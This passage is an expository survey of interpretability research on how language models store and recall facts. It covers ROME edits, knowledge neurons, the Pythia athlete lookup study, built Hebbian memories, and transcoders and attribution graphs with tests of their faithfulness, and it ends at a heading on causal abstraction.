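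ROME then edits one of these middle layers. Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited facts, but only 40.4% on the similar subjects. These tests compare only the old and new answers, so an edit can count as a success even if a third word is more probable than both.

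### Whether localisation predicts where edits work

ROME's success seems to strongly support the lookup account, since tracing identified a place and editing there changed the facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability each layer restored under causal tracing, then edited the fact at each of nine layers and measured how much the new answer's probability rose.

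At layer 6, ROME's default layer for this model, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation should be positive if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and its successor usually edit, but editing those layers still changed them.

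Part of this null result is probably a ceiling effect. ROME averaged above 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success, GPT-2 XL and a second dataset. They also tried editing tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The closest was making the model give the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

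Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well. That would predict a weak correlation within the middle layers, but not successful edits near the bottom or top. The two groups disagree about how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that layers can be reordered with little effect. Hase and colleagues cite work in which swapping layers does great damage, and for that reason call their own explanation surprising.

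The finding doesn't refute the lookup account. Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as informative about where representations carry factual information, and they note that it correctly picked out the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They reject using a successful edit as further evidence for a location, because the two experiments answer different questions. Neel Nanda, who led the Google DeepMind study of factual recall described below, wrote in a comment on Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), *Fact Finding*, that ROME inserts "louder facts" that drown out the old ones. Optimising only for the model's answers cannot distinguish rewriting a fact from adding a second signal that cancels it.

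Some users of the method skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to a model's moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer of an editing toolkit.

### Whether knowledge neurons hold knowledge

A narrower claim came from Dai and colleagues in 2022, who argued that a fact such as Canada's capital depends on two to five "knowledge neurons". To find them, they gave each neuron an attribution score on each prompt:

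```
score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(γ·a) dγ
```

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, and P′ is the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes with that activation. As written, the integral equals the probability at the normal activation minus the probability with the neuron set to zero, so it is an ablation test for one neuron at a time.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar, using 1,000 sentence pairs that test whether a model prefers "those horses" to "that horses". In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, they found one neuron for singular determiners and one for plural. The search identified the plural neuron for every determiner-noun pair with "these" or "those". Setting it to zero made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely. The grammar neurons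 lie in the same upper layers as those found for facts, and the search results are concentrated on them to a similar degree.

So finding a few influential neurons isn't evidence that they store facts in particular. The number is small partly because the procedure keeps neurons that score highly on at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusts that threshold until two to five remain.

The neurons also have too little influence on the model's output to count as the place where it is determined. Editing the number neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the grammatical and the ungrammatical form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Silencing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical before a singular noun but more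 common before plurals. We would expect this effect from a neuron that tracks which words tend to occur together, but not from one that represents grammatical number.

ROME scored higher on reliability, at 96% to 100% in their tests, but its edits generalized poorly to reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with Rome, but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada. After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Scores on larger sets of such reversals and synonyms were far below the reliability scores. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which they do not consider knowledge.

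Meng and colleagues addressed the first example before anyone raised it, writing that ROME's associations run in one direction and that changing both directions takes two edits. Lookup tables normally work this way. A telephone directory sorted by name still stores facts, even though it is useless when you have only the number. How much this limit counts against "knowledge" depends on how one defines the word.

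The toothache example is harder to set aside. If the layer looked up the condition itself, "toothache" and "tooth pain" should produce similar keys, and the edit should carry over. It didn't, so at least at the edited layer, the key seems to belong to the word rather than the condition. This limits what ROME's success shows about the model.

Niu and colleagues also repeated the causal tracing. They found no separation between early feed-forward recall and late attention copying for grammar, or for many individual facts. They still disagree with Hase and colleagues, who suggest that better mechanistic understanding may not help change a model's behaviour. They think the understanding so far has been too narrow, and that work on whole circuits, including attention, should do better.

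### A lookup extracted from Pythia

These experiments don't show how the neurons would carry out a lookup. Nanda and colleagues investigated this in one small case, using the open language model Pythia 2.8B and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave the example that Tiger Woods plays golf, then asked for an athlete's sport. The team kept athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, which may have let in a few lucky guesses.

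Athletes' sports are a good test of factual recall because the separate parts of a name reveal little. The model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan", since people with just one of those names don't generally play basketball. Google DeepMind researchers simplified the model one piece at a time and measured how much accuracy fell with each simplification.

- They replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier for the three sports, built from the weights of one attention head and the model's output matrix. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%, so by that depth the sport is available as a direction in the residual stream.
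- They removed the text before the name, then the attention layers from layer 2 onwards. Either change made only a small difference. Removing attention layer 0 or 1 was catastrophic, because those layers bring the parts of the name together.
- For names of two tokens, they could replace the first two layers by a plain sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

The remaining middle section was a stack of five feed-forward layers, 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons. It receives the summed name, and the sport can be read from its output with 86% accuracy on the two-token names, compared with about 33% for guessing evenly among three sports. With more layers and without the two-token simplification, accuracy reaches 94%. The five layers came directly from the language model, with no separate training for the task, so this result is some of the best evidence that feed-forward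 layers look up facts from names.

The last stage, in which attention heads carry the fact to the end of the prompt, is less selective than "retrieve the person's sport" suggests. Chughtai and colleagues (2024) found that several separate mechanisms add to the scores of possible answers. Some heads extract an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks for something else, while the wording of the question raises the scores of all sports. For example, if the name adds 2 to "basketball" and 2 to "Chicago", and the question adds 2 to each of the three sports, then "basketball" scores 4 and every other candidate scores 2, whereas either contribution alone would have left a tie.

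### What the neurons turned out not to do

The simplest proposal for the five layers was that individual neurons detect full names. A neuron that computes ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each word counts 1 if present and 0 if absent, fires only when both words are present. Several such neurons could together detect each athlete's name, and each would directly add every fact the model has stored about him. The team at Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this account, and all three failed.

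First, if each neuron goes straight from name to facts, the layers should work in parallel. But performance dropped when the team replaced the signal from one of the five layers to another with its average, and it dropped most for signals from layer 2.

Second, the same neurons should matter for every fact about one person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, such as his team and his shirt number, and ablated each neuron in turn. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another. The one moderate correlation was between the year he entered the professional league and the year he played at the Olympics, possibly because both answers are years.

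Third, neurons that act directly on the answer should be doing the combining themselves. The team measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its parts would predict:

```
excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other Jordans) − (other Michaels) + (neither)
```

Each term is an average activation. The excess is 0 for a neuron that adds the effects of the two words and 1 for a neuron that fires only when both are present. The median neuron's own non-linearity accounted for only about 23% of the excess, so most of the combining had happened in earlier layers. The team warns against relying too heavily on this result because it involves differences of differences and many subjective choices.

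A second proposal explained why the layers might need an intermediate step. The input is the sum of a first-name vector and a last-name vector. Any neuron that responds linearly to this sum and fires on both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, because the vectors for the two pairs of names add up to the same total. The early layers could solve this by "hashing", turning each full name into a vector that looks unrelated to those of other names, even names that share a word with it. Later layers could then look up the hashed name.

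A classifier trained to predict sport became more accurate fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5, whereas under pure hashing it should have done no better than chance on the early layers. The feed-forward outputs were also larger for famous names than for invented ones, which pure hashing should treat alike. One prediction of pure hashing did hold, since most layers' outputs went 60% to 70% of the way towards destroying the additive structure of the names. The team considers the strong version of the hypothesis false and thinks a weaker one may be partly true. The weaker version is hard to test because almost any result is compatible with "partly hashing".

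One neuron, in layer 5, was readable. It fires more on baseball players than on other athletes and raises the model's score for baseball. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responds more strongly to the baseball player 89% of the time. Part of its effect comes from amplifying evidence of baseball already in the residual stream. It also fires on unrelated text, including the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links". It looks like one of the clearer examples of the memory cells described by the neuron-level reading, but it covers a whole group of athletes and accounts for only part of the model's recall of their sport.

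### Whether a memorised lookup has parts to find

The team says it mostly failed to explain how the neurons compute the sport. In the fourth part of the study, the Google DeepMind researchers argue that the nature of the task may explain the failure. They distinguish macrofeatures, which many examples share and which help with new ones, from microfeatures, which apply to one example (such as being LeBron James) or a tight cluster of examples. No available macrofeature helps with pure memorisation, because if one did, the network could generalise instead of memorising.

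Circuit analysis breaks a computation into steps with interpretable intermediate results. In pure memorisation, those results can only be mixtures of microfeatures. One can always write a neuron as, say, 3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …, with one term for every athlete. This is exact, but it is just a table of the neuron's activations, and the network's output becomes a sum of such tables, which training has adjusted so that the correct sport gets the highest score. In an image classifier, the table might have a shorter description, such as "detects a vertical edge on the left", but there may be none for memorised facts.

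The intermediate-level description may hold for the lookup's inputs and outputs but not extend to the steps between them. Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early layers as an extended version of the model's token table that assigns vectors to whole names, and studying what those vectors represent and how later layers use them.

The argument removes the reason to expect readable steps, but it doesn't prove they are impossible. A network could still dedicate one neuron to each athlete, which would be inefficient but fully readable. Recalling real facts is also seldom pure memorisation. A surname alone predicts an athlete's sport better than uninformed guessing, and the name's cultural origin may help further, so some macrofeatures should exist. The researchers call such cases memorisation with rules of thumb and expect only the exceptions to resist interpretation. They also trained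 toy networks on arbitrary labels, where no rule of thumb can exist, and found those networks no easier to interpret. They left these experiments out of the write-up because the results were all negative.

Nanda later called the results "fairly negative" and took them as a reason to move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards other tools, such as transcoders.

### Feed-forward layers built to store facts

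Another way to understand a lookup is to build one. Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, showed in late 2025 that one can construct feed-forward layers that store a chosen set of facts. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) presented a much simpler construction that requires no training.

A fact here is a pair of vectors, such as one for "France" and one for "Paris". The layer stores a set of F facts if, for every input vector kᵢ, its output has a larger dot product with the right answer's vector vᵢ than with any other answer's. The construction fills two matrices, A and G, with random numbers and computes the rest directly:

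```
φ(x) = (A·x) ⊙ (G·x)
B = (1/F) · (v₁·φ(k₁)ᵀ + … + v_F·φ(k_F)ᵀ)
output = B·φ(x)
```

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, so φ(x) is the list of hidden activations of a gated layer that lacks the usual SiLU. Substituting B into the last line gives

```
output = (1/F) · (v₁·(φ(k₁)·φ(x)) + … + v_F·(φ(k_F)·φ(x)))
```

The name refers to Donald Hebb, whose theory of learning in the brain inspired memories that store pairs as sums of products. Each stored answer is weighted by how similar its key is to the input. With standard Gaussian entries in A and G, the similarity φ(k)·φ(x) is on average proportional to the square of k·x. For vectors of length 1, a key whose dot product with the input is 0.1 therefore gets, on average, a hundredth of the weight of a matching key. The small weights on thousands of mismatched keys still add up, which limits how many facts can be stored.

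Like W in Meng and colleagues' reading, B maps patterns of hidden activation to values. The plain construction omits the correction for overlapping keys that C⁻¹ supplies in least squares, but one of its improved variants restores a least-squares fit.

If the key and value vectors point evenly in all directions, the number of parameters needed to store F facts grows in proportion to F log F. No method can achieve slower growth, because specifying one of F possible answers takes log₂ F bits and each parameter holds a limited number of bits. A million facts, for example, take about 20 million bits. Unevenly spread vectors, such as those in language models, require additional parameters, and how many depends on the vectors' geometry. Garcia and colleagues report that their layers improve on earlier constructions by factors of 10 to 104 and come within a factor of 6 to 10 of the efficiency of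 layers trained by gradient descent. Inside a transformer block, where attention supplies only an approximate key, the least-squares variant comes within a factor of 3. The block tolerates less error as it stores more facts.

This settles whether a feed-forward layer can work as an efficient associative memory, but it is much weaker evidence about how trained models store facts. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models also store facts at close to the optimal rate, but an unrelated mechanism could reach the same rate. They list pretrained models as a subject for future work.

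The construction differs from trained models in at least three ways. It uses a single layer, whereas Pythia's lookup runs through five that depend on one another. Its first-stage weights are random, so it resembles hashing followed by lookup, and the strong form of that hypothesis failed in Pythia. Trained layers also fit more facts into the same number of parameters, so they must use something the construction leaves out.

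The built layer's neurons have random keys, so labels for what makes each one fire would reveal nothing about the facts the layer stores. Its designers still know exactly where those facts are, and can change one by subtracting its product from B and adding a different product. Researchers who label the neurons of a trained layer could miss its stored facts in the same way.

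## Replacing neurons with sparse features

Labels on single neurons can miss what a layer stores, and under superposition there may be no neuron that represents just one property. Researchers therefore often train a second, wider layer to imitate the first while using only a few of its units at a time, and label the new layer's units instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the "proxy fidelity problem", the question of how well such a substitute matches the original, among the field's open problems.

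### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x, such as the output of a feed-forward layer, and rebuilds it from a large set of fixed directions:

```
fᵢ = ReLU(x·eᵢ + bᵢ)
x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N·d_N + b
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)
```

Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which it adds to the reconstruction. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the trade-off. Designers usually fix the length of the decoder vectors, because training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen the vectors to compensate. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations. Others use JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero.

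The penalty is there because so many directions can reconstruct the same vector in more than one way. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero. If the first is (1, 0), that vector can be reconstructed from the first direction alone, with a total activation of 1, or from twice the first plus the second plus the third, with a total of 4. Both reconstructions are perfect, and the penalty favors the one with the smaller total. This is the right choice if only one property was active in the network, but the loss does not measure whether that was the case.

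### A transcoder is a wider memory

An autoencoder decomposes a vector that the layer has already produced, and leaves out how the layer produced it. To find how a feature before a feed-forward layer affects a feature after it, a researcher would have to follow thousands of neurons through their non-linearities, and the answer would change from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a sparse layer on the whole step from input to output instead:

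```
fᵢ = ReLU(x·eᵢ + bᵢ)
TC(x) = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N·d_N + b
loss = ‖FF(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)
```

Here x is the feed-forward layer's input and FF(x) is its output. The second line has the same form as the sum over neurons in the original layer, with eᵢ as the key, dᵢ as the value and fᵢ as the memory coefficient. A transcoder is therefore also a key-value memory, but it has more cells and fewer of them are active at once. Layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons, nearly all with nonzero coefficients. The transcoder that Ye and colleagues used for this layer has 16,384 cells, of which about 89 are active on an average token.

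Once sparse features replace neurons, features in different layers connect through fixed weights. A feature with activation f_s and value d_s adds f_s·(d_s·e_t) through the residual stream to the input of a later feature with key e_t, apart from a rescaling by normalisation. If the activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.

### Writing to several layers

Similar features often occur in successive layers, each strengthening the next, which makes the chain of causes long. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The Anthropic researchers behind *Circuit Tracing* shortened such chains with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one:

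```
a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l)·x(l))
ŷ(l) = D(1→l)·a(1) + D(2→l)·a(2) + … + D(l→l)·a(l)
loss = Σ ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ·Σ tanh(c·‖dᵢ‖·aᵢ)
```

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, y(l) is the feed-forward output at that layer, and D(1→l) holds the vectors that features in layer 1 write to layer l. The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. The vector dᵢ concatenates the vectors that feature i writes to all layers, so the penalty depends on their combined length as well as on the feature's activation.

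The team trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

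Substituting the transcoder for all the feed-forward layers, while keeping the original attention layers, gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of tests. The team tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest text. Matching outputs also doesn't show how much of the original's mechanism the features explain.

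Errors accumulate from layer to layer in this model, so the researchers build a more exact version for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record each head's attention pattern, and freeze these patterns and the normalisation denominators. At every layer and token position, they also add the difference between the true feed-forward output and the transcoder's version, which appears in the resulting graph as an error node. The output now matches the original model's exactly on that prompt because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder misses. Even a transcoder that always output zero would produce an exact match, because the error nodes would supply every feed-forward output.

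With the non-linearities frozen or bypassed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming edges, so tracing backward through the graph stops there.

Two scores measure how much influence passes through error nodes. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 25% from a second error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces all the way back to the tokens, which is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 in this example. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted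 by the node's influence on the output. In this example, it is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8, or about 0.78.

One of Anthropic's example graphs scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. A graph for the same prompt built with per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source training library, reached about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Unpruned graphs can have millions of edges, so the Anthropic team keeps only the most influential parts, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%.

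### Michael Jordan traced

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence, and the team's graph for this prompt has two main paths. One begins at "plays" and "sport" and activates features for sport in general and features that promote naming a sport, which raise the scores of "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other begins at the name, where a layer-1 feature responds to the pair "Michael Jordan" and activates features for discussion of basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Some features at the name also affect the output through attention heads alone. The effects of the two paths add up at the output, much as Chughtai and colleagues had found for factual recall.

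The boxes in the published diagram are supernodes, groups of features that the researchers put together by hand because the features play similar roles in the prompt. The Michael Jordan supernode includes features for other celebrities. It also includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan, so sparse features can be polysemantic, like the neurons they replace.

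To test the graph, the team suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the name group or the sport group greatly changed the score of "basketball" but had less effect on the other group, which is consistent with two parallel paths. Suppressing the basketball features in between also had a large effect. These tests are coarse, since each one changes many features at once and the researchers generally chose the range of layers with the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so an intervention could not change which positions the heads attended to.

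For the same reason, the graph shows that information moves from the name to the last position but not why the heads attend to the name. This hardly matters for the Michael Jordan prompt, but for prompts whose answer depends on finding the right earlier word, the team found its graphs "essentially useless". Error nodes can limit the graphs just as much. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to its source.

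### Tests of whether the graphs are faithful

Anthropic's own tests gave mixed results. A graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the team perturbed the original model and its prompt-specific replacement in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. Larger transcoders, which have more features, reproduced the size of the effects less accurately.

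A replacement can also reproduce the original outputs through a different computation. In a toy example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). An input with three non-zero coordinates activates three neurons. If that input recurs often in the training data, a transcoder could reduce its sparsity penalty by using a single feature that outputs the whole answer.

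*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrated a similar shortcut in a network whose mechanism was known in advance. The researchers set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 or −1:

```
layer 0:  e = ReLU(a − b − 1)    f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
          g = ReLU(c − d − 1)    h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
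layer 1:  i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)
```

Layer 0 of the network sets e or f to 1 when exactly one of a and b is true, and g or h to 1 when exactly one of c and d is true. Layer 1 then sets i to 1 only when both conditions hold. With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without ever activating a layer-1 feature. Four of its layer-0 features each activated on a different one of the four inputs that make i equal 1, and wrote the final answer directly. Its graph therefore goes straight from input to answer, although the real network computes the answer in layer 1 from the results of layer 0.

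The loss favours this because writing to more layers adds little to an active feature's penalty. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2, so the penalty is at most twice that of a feature that writes to one layer. Four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

A reader of the study objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an input on which the two models disagree. The researchers replied that two different procedures can agree on every input. But their ablation shows that the transcoder's account does wrongly predict the effect of changing the network. The account implies that cutting the connection from layer 0 to layer 1 should do no harm, because nothing in layer 1 uses layer 0's results, but cutting it breaks the network.

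The evidence from language models is less direct. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the output came from layers 0 and 1 of the cross-layer transcoder, whereas in the per-layer one the contribution grew steadily with depth. The two Gemma transcoders came from different projects, and nobody knows the true circuits. Still, the early position of the "Michael Jordan" feature is only weak evidence that the 18-layer model finishes recognising him in layer 1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a preliminary finding from two open cross-layer transcoders that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron.

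In tests on image models, replacing one layer was much easier than replacing them all. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) reports little loss when transcoders replace the late layers of an image classifier, but clear degradation when they replace every layer for every token. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 feed-forward layers in the image generator FLUX.1 without error correction. The generated images kept their composition and object placement but lost textures and other fine details.

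### Learned features against the original neurons

It is still unclear how much of this effort is necessary. Ye and colleagues ran the same tests on autoencoder features, transcoder features and the model's own neurons, and found the differences small. Their main results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B were:

| Units | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Automatic labelling | Absorption (lower is better) |
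|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.699 | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder | 0.637 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.025 |
| All neurons | 1.000 | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.000 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.160 | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.000 |
| All neurons, random weights | 1.000 | 0.798 | 0.679 | 0.007 |

Explained variance is the share of the layer's output that the units reproduce. The full set of neurons scores 1.000 because it is the original layer. The autoencoder fails to reproduce 30% of the output, and the transcoder 36%. Neither row for trained neurons is a fair comparison with these learned layers, since one row uses all 9,216 neurons and the other only ten, while the learned layers use on the order of a hundred units at a time.

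Sparse probing picks the few units that best separate texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how well a classifier trained on those units does on new text. The random network scored 0.798, and the others beat it only slightly: the autoencoder by 0.048, the transcoder by 0.056 and the trained neurons by 0.029. The learned features' gains are nearly twice the neurons', but the margins of error are about 0.15. Much of that uncertainty probably comes from differences between the tasks, which were the same for all the methods, so a task-by-task comparison might detect a small real advantage. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder scored 0.879 and the neurons 0.876.

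On automatic labelling, most of the neurons' disadvantage disappears when only the ten largest activations count. Much of the benefit of learned features may therefore come from ignoring weak activations rather than from better directions. The neurons did best on absorption, which measures how far a simple property, such as starting with the letter S, splits across extra features. Editing units of any type to change one fact about an entity, such as a country's capital, almost never worked, and no score was above 0.012 out of 1.

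An annotator judged the units without knowing their origin and found clear patterns in 27 of 50 transcoder features, but in few neurons or autoencoder features. Most of the transcoder patterns were surface ones, such as single words. The annotator identified ordinary neurons 86% of the time, but relied on the size and spread of their activations. When only the ten largest activations were kept, accuracy fell to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four types.

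Other groups have found larger differences. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work in which autoencoder features did much better than neurons on automatic labelling, even when only the most active neurons were included. Shabalin and Piotrowski offer a partial explanation. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons were about as readable as transcoder features when an automatic judge was given only their strongest activations, but clearly less readable when it was also given weaker ones.

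The same pair found that explained variance poorly predicts how well a replacement preserves the model's behaviour. They kept only the most active neurons and trained one linear map to correct the output. This model reproduced less of the variance than transcoders did, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original's. Part of this gain may come from training the map on next-token probabilities, which ordinary transcoder training does not use.

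### When a feature matches no neuron

Ye and colleagues also compared the transcoder's value vectors with those of the neurons. For 66% of transcoder features, the best match had a cosine similarity below 0.3, which they call unaligned. Only 3.2% had a match above 0.9. In the other direction, 41% of neurons had no counterpart in the transcoder. Many unaligned features were nevertheless readable: 14 in their sample stood for a concept, compared with 8 of 50 unaligned neurons. (The published counts for the feature sample add up to only 43, although the percentage given implies 50.)

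They offer two explanations and say that their analysis can't distinguish between them. The transcoder may have split mixed neurons into simpler parts, or produced features that the layer doesn't have. They support the second explanation by citing Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input. Every occurrence of "press" starts from the same token vector, so even random layers will tend to map those occurrences to similar activations, and an autoencoder can assign them a feature. That feature describes the activations correctly, but the network didn't learn to compute it. The finding is a good reason not to treat interpretability as evidence of a learned mechanism, but it doesn't show that any given feature in a trained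 network is an artifact.

The lack of a matching neuron also doesn't show whether a transcoder is correct or faulty. If n neurons jointly write a feature, and their value vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the feature's cosine similarity with each neuron is 1/√n. This is 0.71 for two neurons, already too low to count as aligned, and 0.29 for twelve, which counts as unaligned. Superposition predicts such features, so a correct transcoder could produce the 66% as easily as a faulty one. The threshold of 0.3 is also well above chance. In a space of Gemma-2-2B's size, a random direction's best match among 9,216 random vectors would be only about 0.08.

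Shabalin and Piotrowski ran two tests that could provide better evidence. The first was retraining from different random weights, because a feature that belongs to the layer should reappear, while an arbitrary one might not. The second checked whether the feature responds to changes in the input as the original layer does.

They treat each gated neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative coefficients. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its key and value both match one such unit with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of all features but 58% to 83% of activations. In early layers of the 4-billion-parameter model, they were almost absent. Ye and colleagues got their 3.2% by using a stricter threshold, studying a middle layer and counting features instead of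 activations, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

Layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 units, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. In the retraining test on this layer, 9,800 of the transcoder's roughly 32,000 features recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. So nearly all the features gained by widening the transcoder depended on the starting point of training.

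The second test compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how each output coordinate changes in response to a tiny change in each input coordinate. The two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, so even the full transcoder responds to small changes quite differently from the layer it imitates. Neuron features alone reached about the same similarity, while all the other features together reached only 0.05.

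In one type of transcoder, the other features had also hardly moved from their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 between their starting and final directions, while neuron features had turned away completely. In another type, most active features of both kinds had moved. Starting each key at a neuron's direction instead raised the share of features whose keys resembled neurons from 11% to 92%, with no loss of accuracy. Evidently, very different sets of units for the same layer can do about equally well on the training loss.

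Most unmatched features in the layers tested, though not all, are therefore more likely to be artefacts. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons activate in layer 22, and no neuron dedicated to the colour does. But transcoder features that mix two to four neurons respond specifically to red. When such a feature is active, a contributing neuron's activations form a cluster separate from those for its unrelated uses, as expected of a real feature in superposition.

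The evidence from two-word phrases is weaker. A transcoder feature fired on the intended phrase for 76% of 1,500 phrases, while neurons did so for almost none. But a random network's activations also reflect which words occur together, so such a feature could describe the input without being part of what the layer computes. The neurons' probing scores on these phrases were still close to perfect, which is another reason to distrust small differences in sparse probing.

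A more decisive experiment would shift the original layer's input along an unmatched feature's key and check whether the layer's output moves along the feature's value by the predicted amount. Adding the value vector directly to the residual stream is easier, but it tests only whether later layers respond to that direction, which they might do even if this layer never produces it. Shabalin and Piotrowski use Jacobians, which cover only infinitesimal changes, and they list the lack of tests under larger interventions as a limitation.

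## Testing a description by intervention: causal abstraction

The experiments described so far change one part of a network, such as a neuron or a group of features, and check whether the output changes roughly as expected. Causal abstraction is stricter, because the researcher writes the description as a small program, and every change to one of its variables must have the same effect as the matching change inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition, which extends earlier work on when a coarse and a detailed causal model describe the same system.

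### Two causal models and a map between them

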